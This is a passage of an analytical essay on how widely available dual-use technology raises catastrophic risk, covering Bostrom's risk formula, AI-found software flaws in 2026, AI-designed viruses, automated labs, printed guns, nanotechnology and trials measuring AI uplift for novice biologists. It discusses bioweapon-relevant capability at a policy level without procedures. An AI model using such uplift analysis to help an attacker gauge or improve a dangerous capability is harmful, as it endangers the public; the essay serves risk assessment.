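One objection is that extremely few people have had both the wish and the ability to kill on a huge scale. Bostrom's main real examples are the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. Two groups are enough to show that q is not zero, but not to estimate it for an ordinary person who suddenly gains the ability. The years of training that experts need today may exclude many impulsive or disturbed people, who could gain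 the ability if technology made that training unnecessary.

The absence of a past catastrophe is weaker evidence of future safety than it seems. Suppose a fixed group of people had the ability for 50 years and no catastrophe followed. By the method used earlier for natural extinction, Nqs is probably below 2.3/50, or 4.6% a year. If the group grows a hundredfold and the newcomers are similar, the same record is compatible with an Nqs of up to 4.6 a year, which would make a catastrophe almost certain within a year. If nobody had the ability during those 50 years, the record contains no information about q.

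Because q is so uncertain, the estimated risk depends on how an analyst handles that uncertainty. Suppose 10 million people are capable and s is 0.1, as before, but there is a 90% chance that q is practically zero and a 10% chance that it is 1 in a million. The average q is still 1 in 10 million, but the chance of a catastrophe within a decade is about 10%, whereas putting the average into the formula gives 63%. Sotos claims that allowing for a spread around the average always makes survival less likely. That is true if the spread is between people, since one very determined person is enough, but not if it reflects our ignorance of how dangerous people in general are.

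According to the formula, halving the apocalyptic residual, q, nearly halves the yearly risk when Nqs is small, but Bostrom estimates that it would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%. He assumes that nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require, and spreads his uncertainty evenly across several factors of ten. Halving the number of potential attackers moves it by only 0.3 of a factor of ten, so if the uncertainty covers three to six factors of ten, the outcome changes in just 5 to 10% of cases. In the rest, there are still enough attackers or there were too few to begin with.

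Both answers can be right because they describe different situations. A check that stops half of all attackers helps a lot when the expected number of successful attacks is well below one a year, but very little when dozens are expected and one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### How many successes it takes

Bostrom separates ease from destructiveness with two examples. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team needs a year to produce a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. He expects civilisation would then probably last only a few years.

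Suppose that some team succeeds once every two years on average in either world. Over a decade, the bombs would hit about five cities, and the death toll would be horrifying but far below 1.2 billion. In the other world, the chance of at least one success in that time is 1 − e^(−5), or 99.3%. The formula for P applies directly only to this second world. For the bombs, an analyst would need to calculate the chance of hundreds of successes, which becomes substantial only if making a bomb is very easy.

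The choice of threshold can hide this difference. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper, in which each of 10 billion people has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. The average time to extinction was 8,000 years. But those inputs imply a rate of 1,000 releases a year at the start, so the first would come after about nine hours on average, and the civilisation would probably cross Bostrom's threshold within a day. Most people would die almost immediately. The 8,000 years presumably refers to a small remnant, which contains few attackers and grows by 2% a year between attacks.

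### Whether defence keeps up

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the phrase has several meanings, including the temptation to attack, the amount of damage and the difficulty of an operation, and argues that a single definition would probably not be useful. The access argument depends on whether s falls as fast as N rises.

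In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains, they found that extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. One intuition is that an attacker with a small budget can look for an unguarded gap, while a defender with a large enough budget can close nearly all of them. The finding gives no reason to think that organisations that don't invest in defence will be safer.

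A later formal model, in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), is less encouraging. It compares how much one more unit of AI investment helps each side in computer security. A defender can start with the advantage and lose some of it as its own investment grows, though it may still be getting safer overall, because the comparison covers only the next unit of spending. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found that results vary widely between technologies, and that missiles, for example, probably favour attackers.

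### Software flaws in 2026

Computer security is a real example of a dual-use ability spreading quickly. AI that helps a developer find and fix a flaw in a program can also help an attacker find and exploit it. By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tally gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the discoveries to researchers working with AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*).

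The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, but the number exploited grew because the total grew. At 1.4%, the 2025 total would include about 670 exploited flaws, and VulnCheck had already listed 1,363 for 2026.

Other lists also show an increase, but a slower one. The security group Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose 105% from a year earlier, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, 2026). KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to that list in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than its figure for 2025. Google's researchers, whose count is much smaller, recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, 2026).

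The 1.4% is a poor measure of how well defenders are doing. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations can now register flaws, which inflates the published total. The lists also lag, since attackers may first use a flaw months after its publication. They count flaws rather than victims, and attackers can use one flaw against many organisations.

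Attackers are exploiting flaws sooner after publication, with the median time VulnCheck measured falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers found that attackers were getting better at using AI to study software patches and exploit the flaws those patches fix. But a VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Talos expects the surge in discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through decades of old code, because the models have found known kinds of flaw and developers can use the models to check new code before release. Discoveries of one earlier kind of flaw rose from 2000 to 2005 and then declined.

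The number of exploited software flaws rose as the ability to attack software spread, and civilisation survived. Software attackers often want money, a far more common motive than a wish to kill everyone. But each successful attack usually does limited harm, so the premise that a few successes are enough to cause catastrophe mostly fails for software.

### Why bodies are harder to protect

Software is also unusually easy to repair. A developer can write a patch once and send it to millions of machines, and an owner with a good backup can restore a wrecked computer. Protecting people from a new disease takes more steps, and anyone who dies before they are finished can't be brought back. Researchers have to find and test a vaccine or treatment, manufacturers then have to make enough doses for everyone who needs one, and health workers have to deliver them to people who are willing to take them.

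Having the better AI may not be enough to close that gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that even a very capable protein-structure predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. Sotos cites a theorem that no program can stop every possible piece of self-replicating software, and suggests that by analogy no medical treatment can stop every engineered agent. Even if the analogy holds, it rules out only a perfect defence. A combination of measures could still make s very small, and some, such as masks, can work before anyone has identified the agent.

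The more harm one successful attack could do, the smaller s must be. A defence that stopped 98.6% of attacks would have a 76% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. Such a defence would be excellent for most computer networks but inadequate against an agent that could kill billions.

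## Checking what AI can design and what can be made from a design

In the access argument, N leaves out anyone who has a design but could not carry an attack through to the end. Claims that AI will let people "make anything" often skip the steps in between, and five questions bring them back:

1. Is there a valid design?
2. Can the maker get the materials and equipment?
3. Does production need skill that the maker lacks?
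4. Does the product work?
5. Can the maker produce enough of it to matter?

A computer can propose a new crystal in moments, but confirming what has been made can take years. An AI system called GNoME predicted a large set of new crystals. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robots in research, cites a critique by Cheetham and Seshadri, who found little evidence that the candidates were at once new, credible and useful. A separate project, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, uses robots to make materials. By its amended count, it made 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 63%. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the count was amended because outside researchers had questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Settling the count took years, and four compounds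 are still inconclusive.

### Viruses designed with AI

In 2025 researchers used AI to write complete sets of genetic instructions for new viruses, then built and tested some of them. Sixteen worked, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). All are bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They are more than 90% similar to known viruses and dangerous only to the bacterium *E. coli*, Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* The AI's developers had not trained it on viruses that infect plants or animals. Viruses like these might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

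Earlier the same year, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an assessment by the main US scientific advisory body, had concluded that no available AI tool could design a virus from scratch. The bacteriophages made at least part of that conclusion out of date within months. How much is debatable, because the working designs closely resembled existing viruses. Chan and colleagues cite a study that makes this point and adds that limited novelty does not remove the safety concern.

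The bacteriophages pass all five tests, but conditions were favourable. The team had a laboratory and the skills to use it. *E. coli* is one of the easiest organisms to grow, and testing a virus on a dish of it quickly shows whether the virus works. Scale is hardly an obstacle either, since a working virus copies itself. A virus that infects people would be much harder to assess, because experiments on cells in a dish cannot show how a disease would spread through a population.

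Experts infer that AI can now contribute to designing a whole virus, but not that it can design a pandemic. Chan and colleagues found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and confirming in the laboratory that it worked. They treat designing a protein, producing a whole genome, building something that lives and building something dangerous as separate achievements. A new sequence can easily be harmless, and a virus would need several further traits to threaten large numbers of people.

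There is less agreement about how long this will last. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that nobody knows whether full ability to design viruses is six months or a year away once the first signs appear. It is also unclear whether a model would need data on dangerous viruses or could extrapolate from harmless ones, which would be harder to guard against. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, opposes extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life without safeguards. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that there is still time to build layered defences. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, written by engineers, points out that a digital sequence is several steps from a real threat, and that each step, such as ordering the DNA, is a chance to intervene.

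### Laboratories that run themselves

If the steps after design are the main obstacle, robots that carry them out could matter more than a better design tool. A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that chooses each experiment based on the results of the last. Researchers grade these laboratories on a five-level scale borrowed from self-driving cars, where level five is full autonomy. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) lists only a handful that have reached level four, where design, execution and analysis need minimal human help.

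The A-Lab, one of the handful, works through the night at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Sisson. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots often can't recover, so a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed and tries to fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras. People also decide what to investigate.

OpenAI connected GPT-5, a 2025 model, to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks and asked it to lower the cost of making a standard protein from a mixture of cell machinery, without living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the production cost by 40%. Software checked each plan before it ran, to screen out experiments that looked plausible in text but that the robots could not perform.

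*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes the human work as largely preparing, loading and unloading supplies. OpenAI says people also had to oversee improvements to the protocol. These tasks are modest but still require a trained technician. The result also covers only one protein, and most such reactions yield much more in a test tube than in the tiny wells that robots use, so the recipe that works best at one scale may not work best at another.

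In September 2026 Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a robot scientist that studies yeast. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), it identifies questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and refines its own knowledge. Google followed in October with AI agents that design molecules and test them on a liquid-handling robot. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on the project, describes how the system mistakenly identified a molecule as better. A control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target, and the system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its staff still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots.

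That false hit was easy to catch because the experiment included the right control. Other errors give no sign that anything went wrong. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and swapped samples among the problems of automated biology. A robot that works 100 times as fast can also produce 100 times as many wrong results in the same time.

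Physical faults are another problem, partly because many robot arms follow fixed instructions that work only if every object is in its exact place. Wu and colleagues staged three faults: an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. Human operators then used a remote-controlled arm to fix them. Picking up the fallen vial, which would be easy for a person at the bench, was the hardest task because the arm had to move in every direction and tilt.

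Some systems can already recover from surprises. While *Qumus* (2026), an AI system that makes ultra-thin materials, was processing a chip, a person removed the chip without warning. The system detected this through its camera and started a new one. It then mislabelled the material, got no useful result, recognised that something had gone wrong, and started again and succeeded, all without human help. This single demonstration doesn't give a success rate, but it makes the assumption that robots can't handle the unexpected a poor basis for long-term confidence.

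AI models' scientific reasoning is improving too. Britain's research funding agency ARIA built simulated worlds with invented laws of nature and had AI models run experiments to discover those laws. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) found that the models' ability increased significantly over about six months. GPT-5.5 discovered all five rules of the invented chemistry, but no more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics. In a separate test, the models searched for the best mixture of 40 ingredients. One reached the highest average quality but used about 159 experiments per attempt, while another used about 35. The extra 124 experiments used only computing time and lost points in the simulation, but each would use up materials and machine time in a real laboratory.

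Automated laboratories reduce the need for skill more than the need for equipment. A person who directs one doesn't need manual skill, but somebody has to own, stock and repair the robots. If a company owns them, it can also see what its customers ask for and refuse requests.

### 3D-printed firearms

Guns provide a long public record of what happens when anyone can download a dangerous design. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, published files for a mostly plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the US State Department, citing arms export rules, told the group to take them down. By then, copies were on file-sharing sites that the department did not control.

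The design spread within days, but the harm came much more slowly. In 2014 a Japanese court sentenced a man to two years in prison for making printed guns, although he had not shot anyone. In 2019 an attacker in Halle, Germany, killed two people using homemade weapons, some with printed parts. His weapons jammed repeatedly, which probably saved lives. Later designs were more reliable, and fighters opposing Myanmar's military government used printed guns after the 2021 coup. In December 2024, American police said the pistol they found on the suspect in the killing of a health insurance executive appeared to be at least partly 3D-printed.

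Broader figures are harder to interpret. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the US Supreme Court noted that police sent about 1,600 "ghost guns", which lack serial numbers, for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. These counts include guns assembled from commercial kits, so they don't show how many were printed. Part of the rise may also be due to police looking harder. And where factory-made guns are easy to buy, many people who used a homemade gun could have used another gun instead.

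Governments have tried to control both gun design files and the physical items. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute files for printing guns to people who are not licensed manufacturers. The Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some gun kits as firearms, so sellers must add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. A law against sharing files can punish a distributor and may discourage others, but it can't recall copies already shared. Rules about parts, finished guns and ammunition still work after a design has spread, because they apply to things someone has to buy, store or carry.

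Printed guns are a weaker precedent for catastrophe. Even if each one killed ten people, it would take 80 million of them to cause the 800 million deaths of a global catastrophe. This limit on scale, the subject of the fifth question, is nearly the only thing keeping the risk low. A pathogen that spreads by itself would not have that limit, so the slow growth of harm from printed guns gives little reassurance about pathogens. The speed at which the files spread is a better guide, because it didn't depend on the files being for guns.

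### Molecular manufacturing and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place. With a design and a supply of simple chemicals, they could make almost any stable structure, including more assemblers.

Drexler also worked out how fast such machines could multiply. If each machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, their number doubles 36 times in ten hours, turning one machine into about 69 billion. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, except that, as Drexler noted, the chemicals would run out long before then. The "grey goo" fear is that escaped machines could consume living things instead of relying on a supply of special chemicals.

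Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He reasoned that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to manage every atom nearby, which would take many tiny "fingers". Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit and would stick to whatever they moved.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that cells already build complex molecules without them. In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley accepted the example but objected that the machinery of cells works in water, and he saw no way for it to make products such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water and would guide whole molecules mechanically, rather than pick up single atoms. Cells show that molecular machines can build things, but they make too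 limited a range of products to show that such machines could build *almost anything*. *A Matter of Size*, a 2006 review by the US National Research Council, concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve, and called for experiments.

By then Drexler no longer thought self-replicating machines were necessary. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix described a nanofactory, a device in which fixed molecular machinery makes products and, on request, the parts of another factory. Such machinery could not move around, live off natural resources or evolve. Building grey goo would therefore be a difficult separate project with little to gain, and they thought governments should ban it. They worried more about people using nanofactories to make weapons, which would be easier and would attract more money. This is again the access argument,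 since the danger comes from whoever owns a dual-use machine.

Nobody has built a nanofactory. Physicists have been able to push single atoms into place since 1989, but moving them one at a time is far too slow for manufacturing. Chemists can fold DNA into planned shapes. The most relevant recent progress is in proteins, because Drexler suggested in 1981 that designing them could be the first step towards molecular machines. AI now designs proteins well. Chan and colleagues describe AI-designed proteins that worked in laboratory tests, and Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, published in October 2026, reports that the company's agents found molecules that bind tightly to cancer targets. But binding to a target is much simpler than assembling other molecules to order. Molecular manufacturing has at best a partial answer to the first of the five questions, so for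 now it adds essentially nothing to N. Someone estimating risk over several decades would have less reason to leave it out.

### What AI has made cheap

AI has made it much easier to produce ideas, designs and analyses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives an example from medicine. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that he thought might treat liver scarring, and an AI agent chose three. Two of the agent's drugs worked on human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. Choosing the drugs took no new equipment, but testing them took living cells and a laboratory, and learning whether they help patients will take years more.

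Mathematicians can often check an idea with a computer at almost no cost. But in biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, as Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Automation helps, but Google DeepMind notes that automated laboratories are costly, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster.

How much AI speeds up a project depends on how long each stage takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product takes 10 weeks to design, 10 to make and 20 to test. If AI makes the design instant, the total falls from 40 weeks to 30. If robots then cut the making to one week, the total falls to 21. Further improvements in design or making can't bring it below 20 weeks unless testing gets faster too.

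One way around that limit is to test many designs at once, as Ginkgo's laboratory did with thousands of mixtures per round. This raises the chance that at least one works, though each test takes just as long. Another way would be to make predictions so reliable that people could skip some tests. The National Academies identify automated laboratories that reduce or remove the need for testing as a significant development to watch for. Neither way is easy for someone working alone and in secret, who can't run a large automated laboratory and can't safely check predictions about a dangerous product.

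Skill is the most disputed of the five. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and that practical laboratory skill is still a substantial barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can overcome such a barrier, but it doesn't show how many others gave up or failed, and it involved chemistry rather than biology. Some know-how is also becoming easier to pass on, because scientists now write parts of their working methods into short instruction files for AI agents, which other laboratories can copy. A file can record which step usually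 goes wrong, but a beginner still has to carry out that step, and measuring how much the advice helps requires testing beginners in a laboratory.

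## Measuring how much AI helps inexperienced people in the laboratory

To measure how much AI helps beginners, researchers give it to some of them, withhold it from others, and compare how far each group gets. The difference, called uplift, is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. The comparison group needs access to search engines, textbooks and videos, because people without a chatbot would still have those. Comparing AI with no help at all would overstate the uplift by including things people could have looked up.

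The value of an uplift study also depends on who took part, which models they used and what they did. Results for biology undergraduates may not apply to people who never studied science, or to working scientists. Advice from last year's models may be much worse than advice from today's, and answering questions about an experiment is a different task from doing one. Small studies can also miss large effects. If 5 of 100 people succeed without AI and 10 of 100 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, but a gap that large would appear about one time in five even if AI made no difference.

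### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five routine laboratory tasks.

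Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody told them how to do the tasks. They had to find a procedure and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety filters. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success, completing all three "core" tasks, before the trial so that they could not switch to a more favorable one afterwards.

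Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. Active Site also gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Extension | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference on the first core task came closest to significance, and the AI group also completed that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then split the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the other group. These 21 results are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also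 completed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than the count suggests.

Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimate that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold effect, but AI could have doubled the success rate or slightly reduced it.

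So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to support stronger conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for core success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had also expected more successes. Given the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting one to between 17% and 18%.

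The same few people also tended to succeed at more than one hard task. Only those who had passed the first core task could attempt the third. If success at the second and third had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have passed both, but four did in one group and five in the other. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the average beginner's results are a poor guide to what the most capable beginners can do, and the most capable matter more for the access argument.

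### Biology problems on paper

AI made a much larger difference in a study of written work that also appeared in February 2026. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, took on longer tasks. Most did one task each, either with or without AI.

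AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. The study's headline claim that beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate is based on a ratio of odds.

Experts had attempted four of the question sets, and beginners with AI outscored them on three. On one of these, the beginners averaged 28% and the experts 22%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that the beginners were as capable as experts in general. Also, only ten beginners answered the shorter questions, which is a small sample even if each person gave many answers.

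The best AI model working alone often did better than beginners using AI. On one set, the model scored 49% and the beginners scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues infer that the beginners were not using the models well, perhaps because they sometimes distrusted correct answers.

Beginners with AI did no better on one long problem, scoring 53% against 58% for those without it. Everyone received the most relevant scientific paper at the start, which may have removed much of AI's advantage. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is weak evidence.

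### How both results can be true

Beginners' lack of manual skill does not fully explain the result, even if AI gave them the knowledge they needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of beginners find a workable plan using the internet and 30% find one using AI. If one in five of those with a workable plan can carry it out, 2% of the internet group and 6% of the AI group succeed. Poor manual skill lowers both success rates, but the AI group is still three times as likely to succeed.

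In groups the size of Active Site's, those rates would mean one or two successes in one group and four or five in the other, a difference that chance could easily hide. Poor manual skill can therefore make uplift hard to detect, but it can't eliminate uplift by itself. If the true effect in the trial was small, AI must also have helped less with planning at the bench than it did on paper, or made some later step harder.

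One possible reason is that the internet group had eight weeks, enough time to find published procedures for routine work. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what a healthy sample looks like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to learn from text.

People also had trouble getting good help from the models. Experts write test questions in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to pass the first core task. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

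Safeguards do not explain the difference between the studies. Active Site used models without safety filters, and about 90% of the AI users in the written study showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

### Wrong advice from the 2025 models

The AI group's falling confidence was at least partly justified. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by a team from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined the trial participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. It looked closely at the second core task, the only one on which the AI group had done worse. That task began with a choice of materials and method, where an AI model should have been most useful because the choice required no manual skill.

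The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 used both the right materials and a method that could work in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29).

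If all 60 people who requested materials had received the right advice and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes, a rate of 32% instead of 16%. The internet group's rate was 18%. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. But it shows that the trial could have had the same result even if manual skill were not a high barrier, since wrong advice could account for a large part of the failures on this task.

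Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They also handle poorly written questions, which beginners often write, much better than the 2025 models did. A new trial might therefore find greater uplift, although better advice in a transcript doesn't prove that a beginner would follow it successfully.

Both the Active Site trial and the written study used models from around mid-2025, which newer ones have superseded. Active Site added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks of its trial. The estimated 1.4-fold uplift, the 17% accuracy on written problems and the finding that AI gave no significant advantage all apply to those older models. The internet group's results will stay useful for longer because they show how often beginners succeeded with ordinary online help, which gives later trials a baseline.

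Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in a post for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that four new leading models came out while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Righetti would like to see such trials perhaps twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model.

### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

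People who regard tacit knowledge as a strong barrier can point out that about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. Someone working alone would have to obtain these. The tasks were also separate from one another and, in places, simpler than in real research, so completing them doesn't show that someone could run a whole project.

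*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term “tacit knowledge” covers both easy and hard skills. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. It accepts that this last skill, a form of expert judgement, is a real barrier. As its main evidence that basic skills are common, it cites the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international biology competition each year.

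But most of those students had teachers, and the figures leave out people who tried and gave up. The Active Site trial is better evidence because nobody taught the participants, and its results give each side some support. Hong and colleagues expected the first core task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group passed it. Far fewer passed the second and third.

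Tacit knowledge is therefore a real obstacle, but it doesn't stop all beginners. How much protection it provides depends on which skills a harmful project would require. Jia and colleagues believe the simplest forms of misuse would require only basic skills. The trial can't show whether they are right, because it tested low-risk work with most of the logistical problems removed.

### Can AI tell whether an experiment worked?

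Even with a correct plan, a beginner has to judge whether each step has worked. An AI model that could interpret a photograph or an instrument reading would replace some of the judgement people gain from experience. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of this ability in November 2026, with 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments.

GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, up from 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech. Despite this large improvement, some of the remaining mistakes were basic. When asked to count colonies of cells on a plate, GPT-6 Astra missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. In another task, it recognized two different patterns but matched them to the wrong samples,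 so it picked the wrong colony. A beginner might base a week's work on an error like that, which a trained person might notice immediately.

An international team connected seven models to real automated laboratories. Over 4,079 experiments, the models proposed mixtures, machines made and measured them, and the models used the results to choose what to try next. GPT-5.5 scored about 91 for this kind of optimisation in a simulation but only about 16 with real equipment. Machines did all the handling, so human handling errors can't explain the drop. In the hardest set of mixtures, none of the 54 attempts met the target. The models often dealt badly with noisy measurements and drifting equipment. When the equipment developed a fault partway through, one Claude model detected that an old recipe now gave a different result, but it kept mixing data from before and after the fault and recovered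 only in the last round.

GPT-5.5 is also older than GPT-6 Astra, so its score in the real laboratory may understate what newer models can do. GPT-6 Astra scored about 97 on the simulated version, but that score is a poor predictor of its performance with real equipment, given the gap between GPT-5.5's simulated and real scores.

Choosing the next experiment is even harder for the models than interpreting the last one. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five models the records from 20 real research projects up to the point of a decision, then compared each model's choice with the laboratory's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting about 41% of the criteria. Across all five models, the pass rate was 47% on criteria about identifying something and 21% on those that required a choice, a commitment or a ranking. No model met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment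 should come first.

Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, sells this kind of data, so it benefits if models appear to need more of it. A laboratory's actual decision also isn't always the best one. But Reilly and colleagues took five decisions that every model had got wrong and gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint that pointed to relevant evidence without stating the answer, and it then got all five right. Although they ran each only once, the result suggests that the model often had the necessary knowledge and failed to apply it.

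### Help for trained people

A trained scientist is much more likely than a beginner to supply a hint like that. Scientists can also recognise bad advice and carry out good advice, so the same model may help them more. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of one routine laboratory procedure 79-fold. OpenAI has since superseded that model, and a 79-fold gain in one procedure does not make a whole project 79 times faster.

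Physical work still limits how fast many scientists can do research. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so the sample may include too many frequent AI users.

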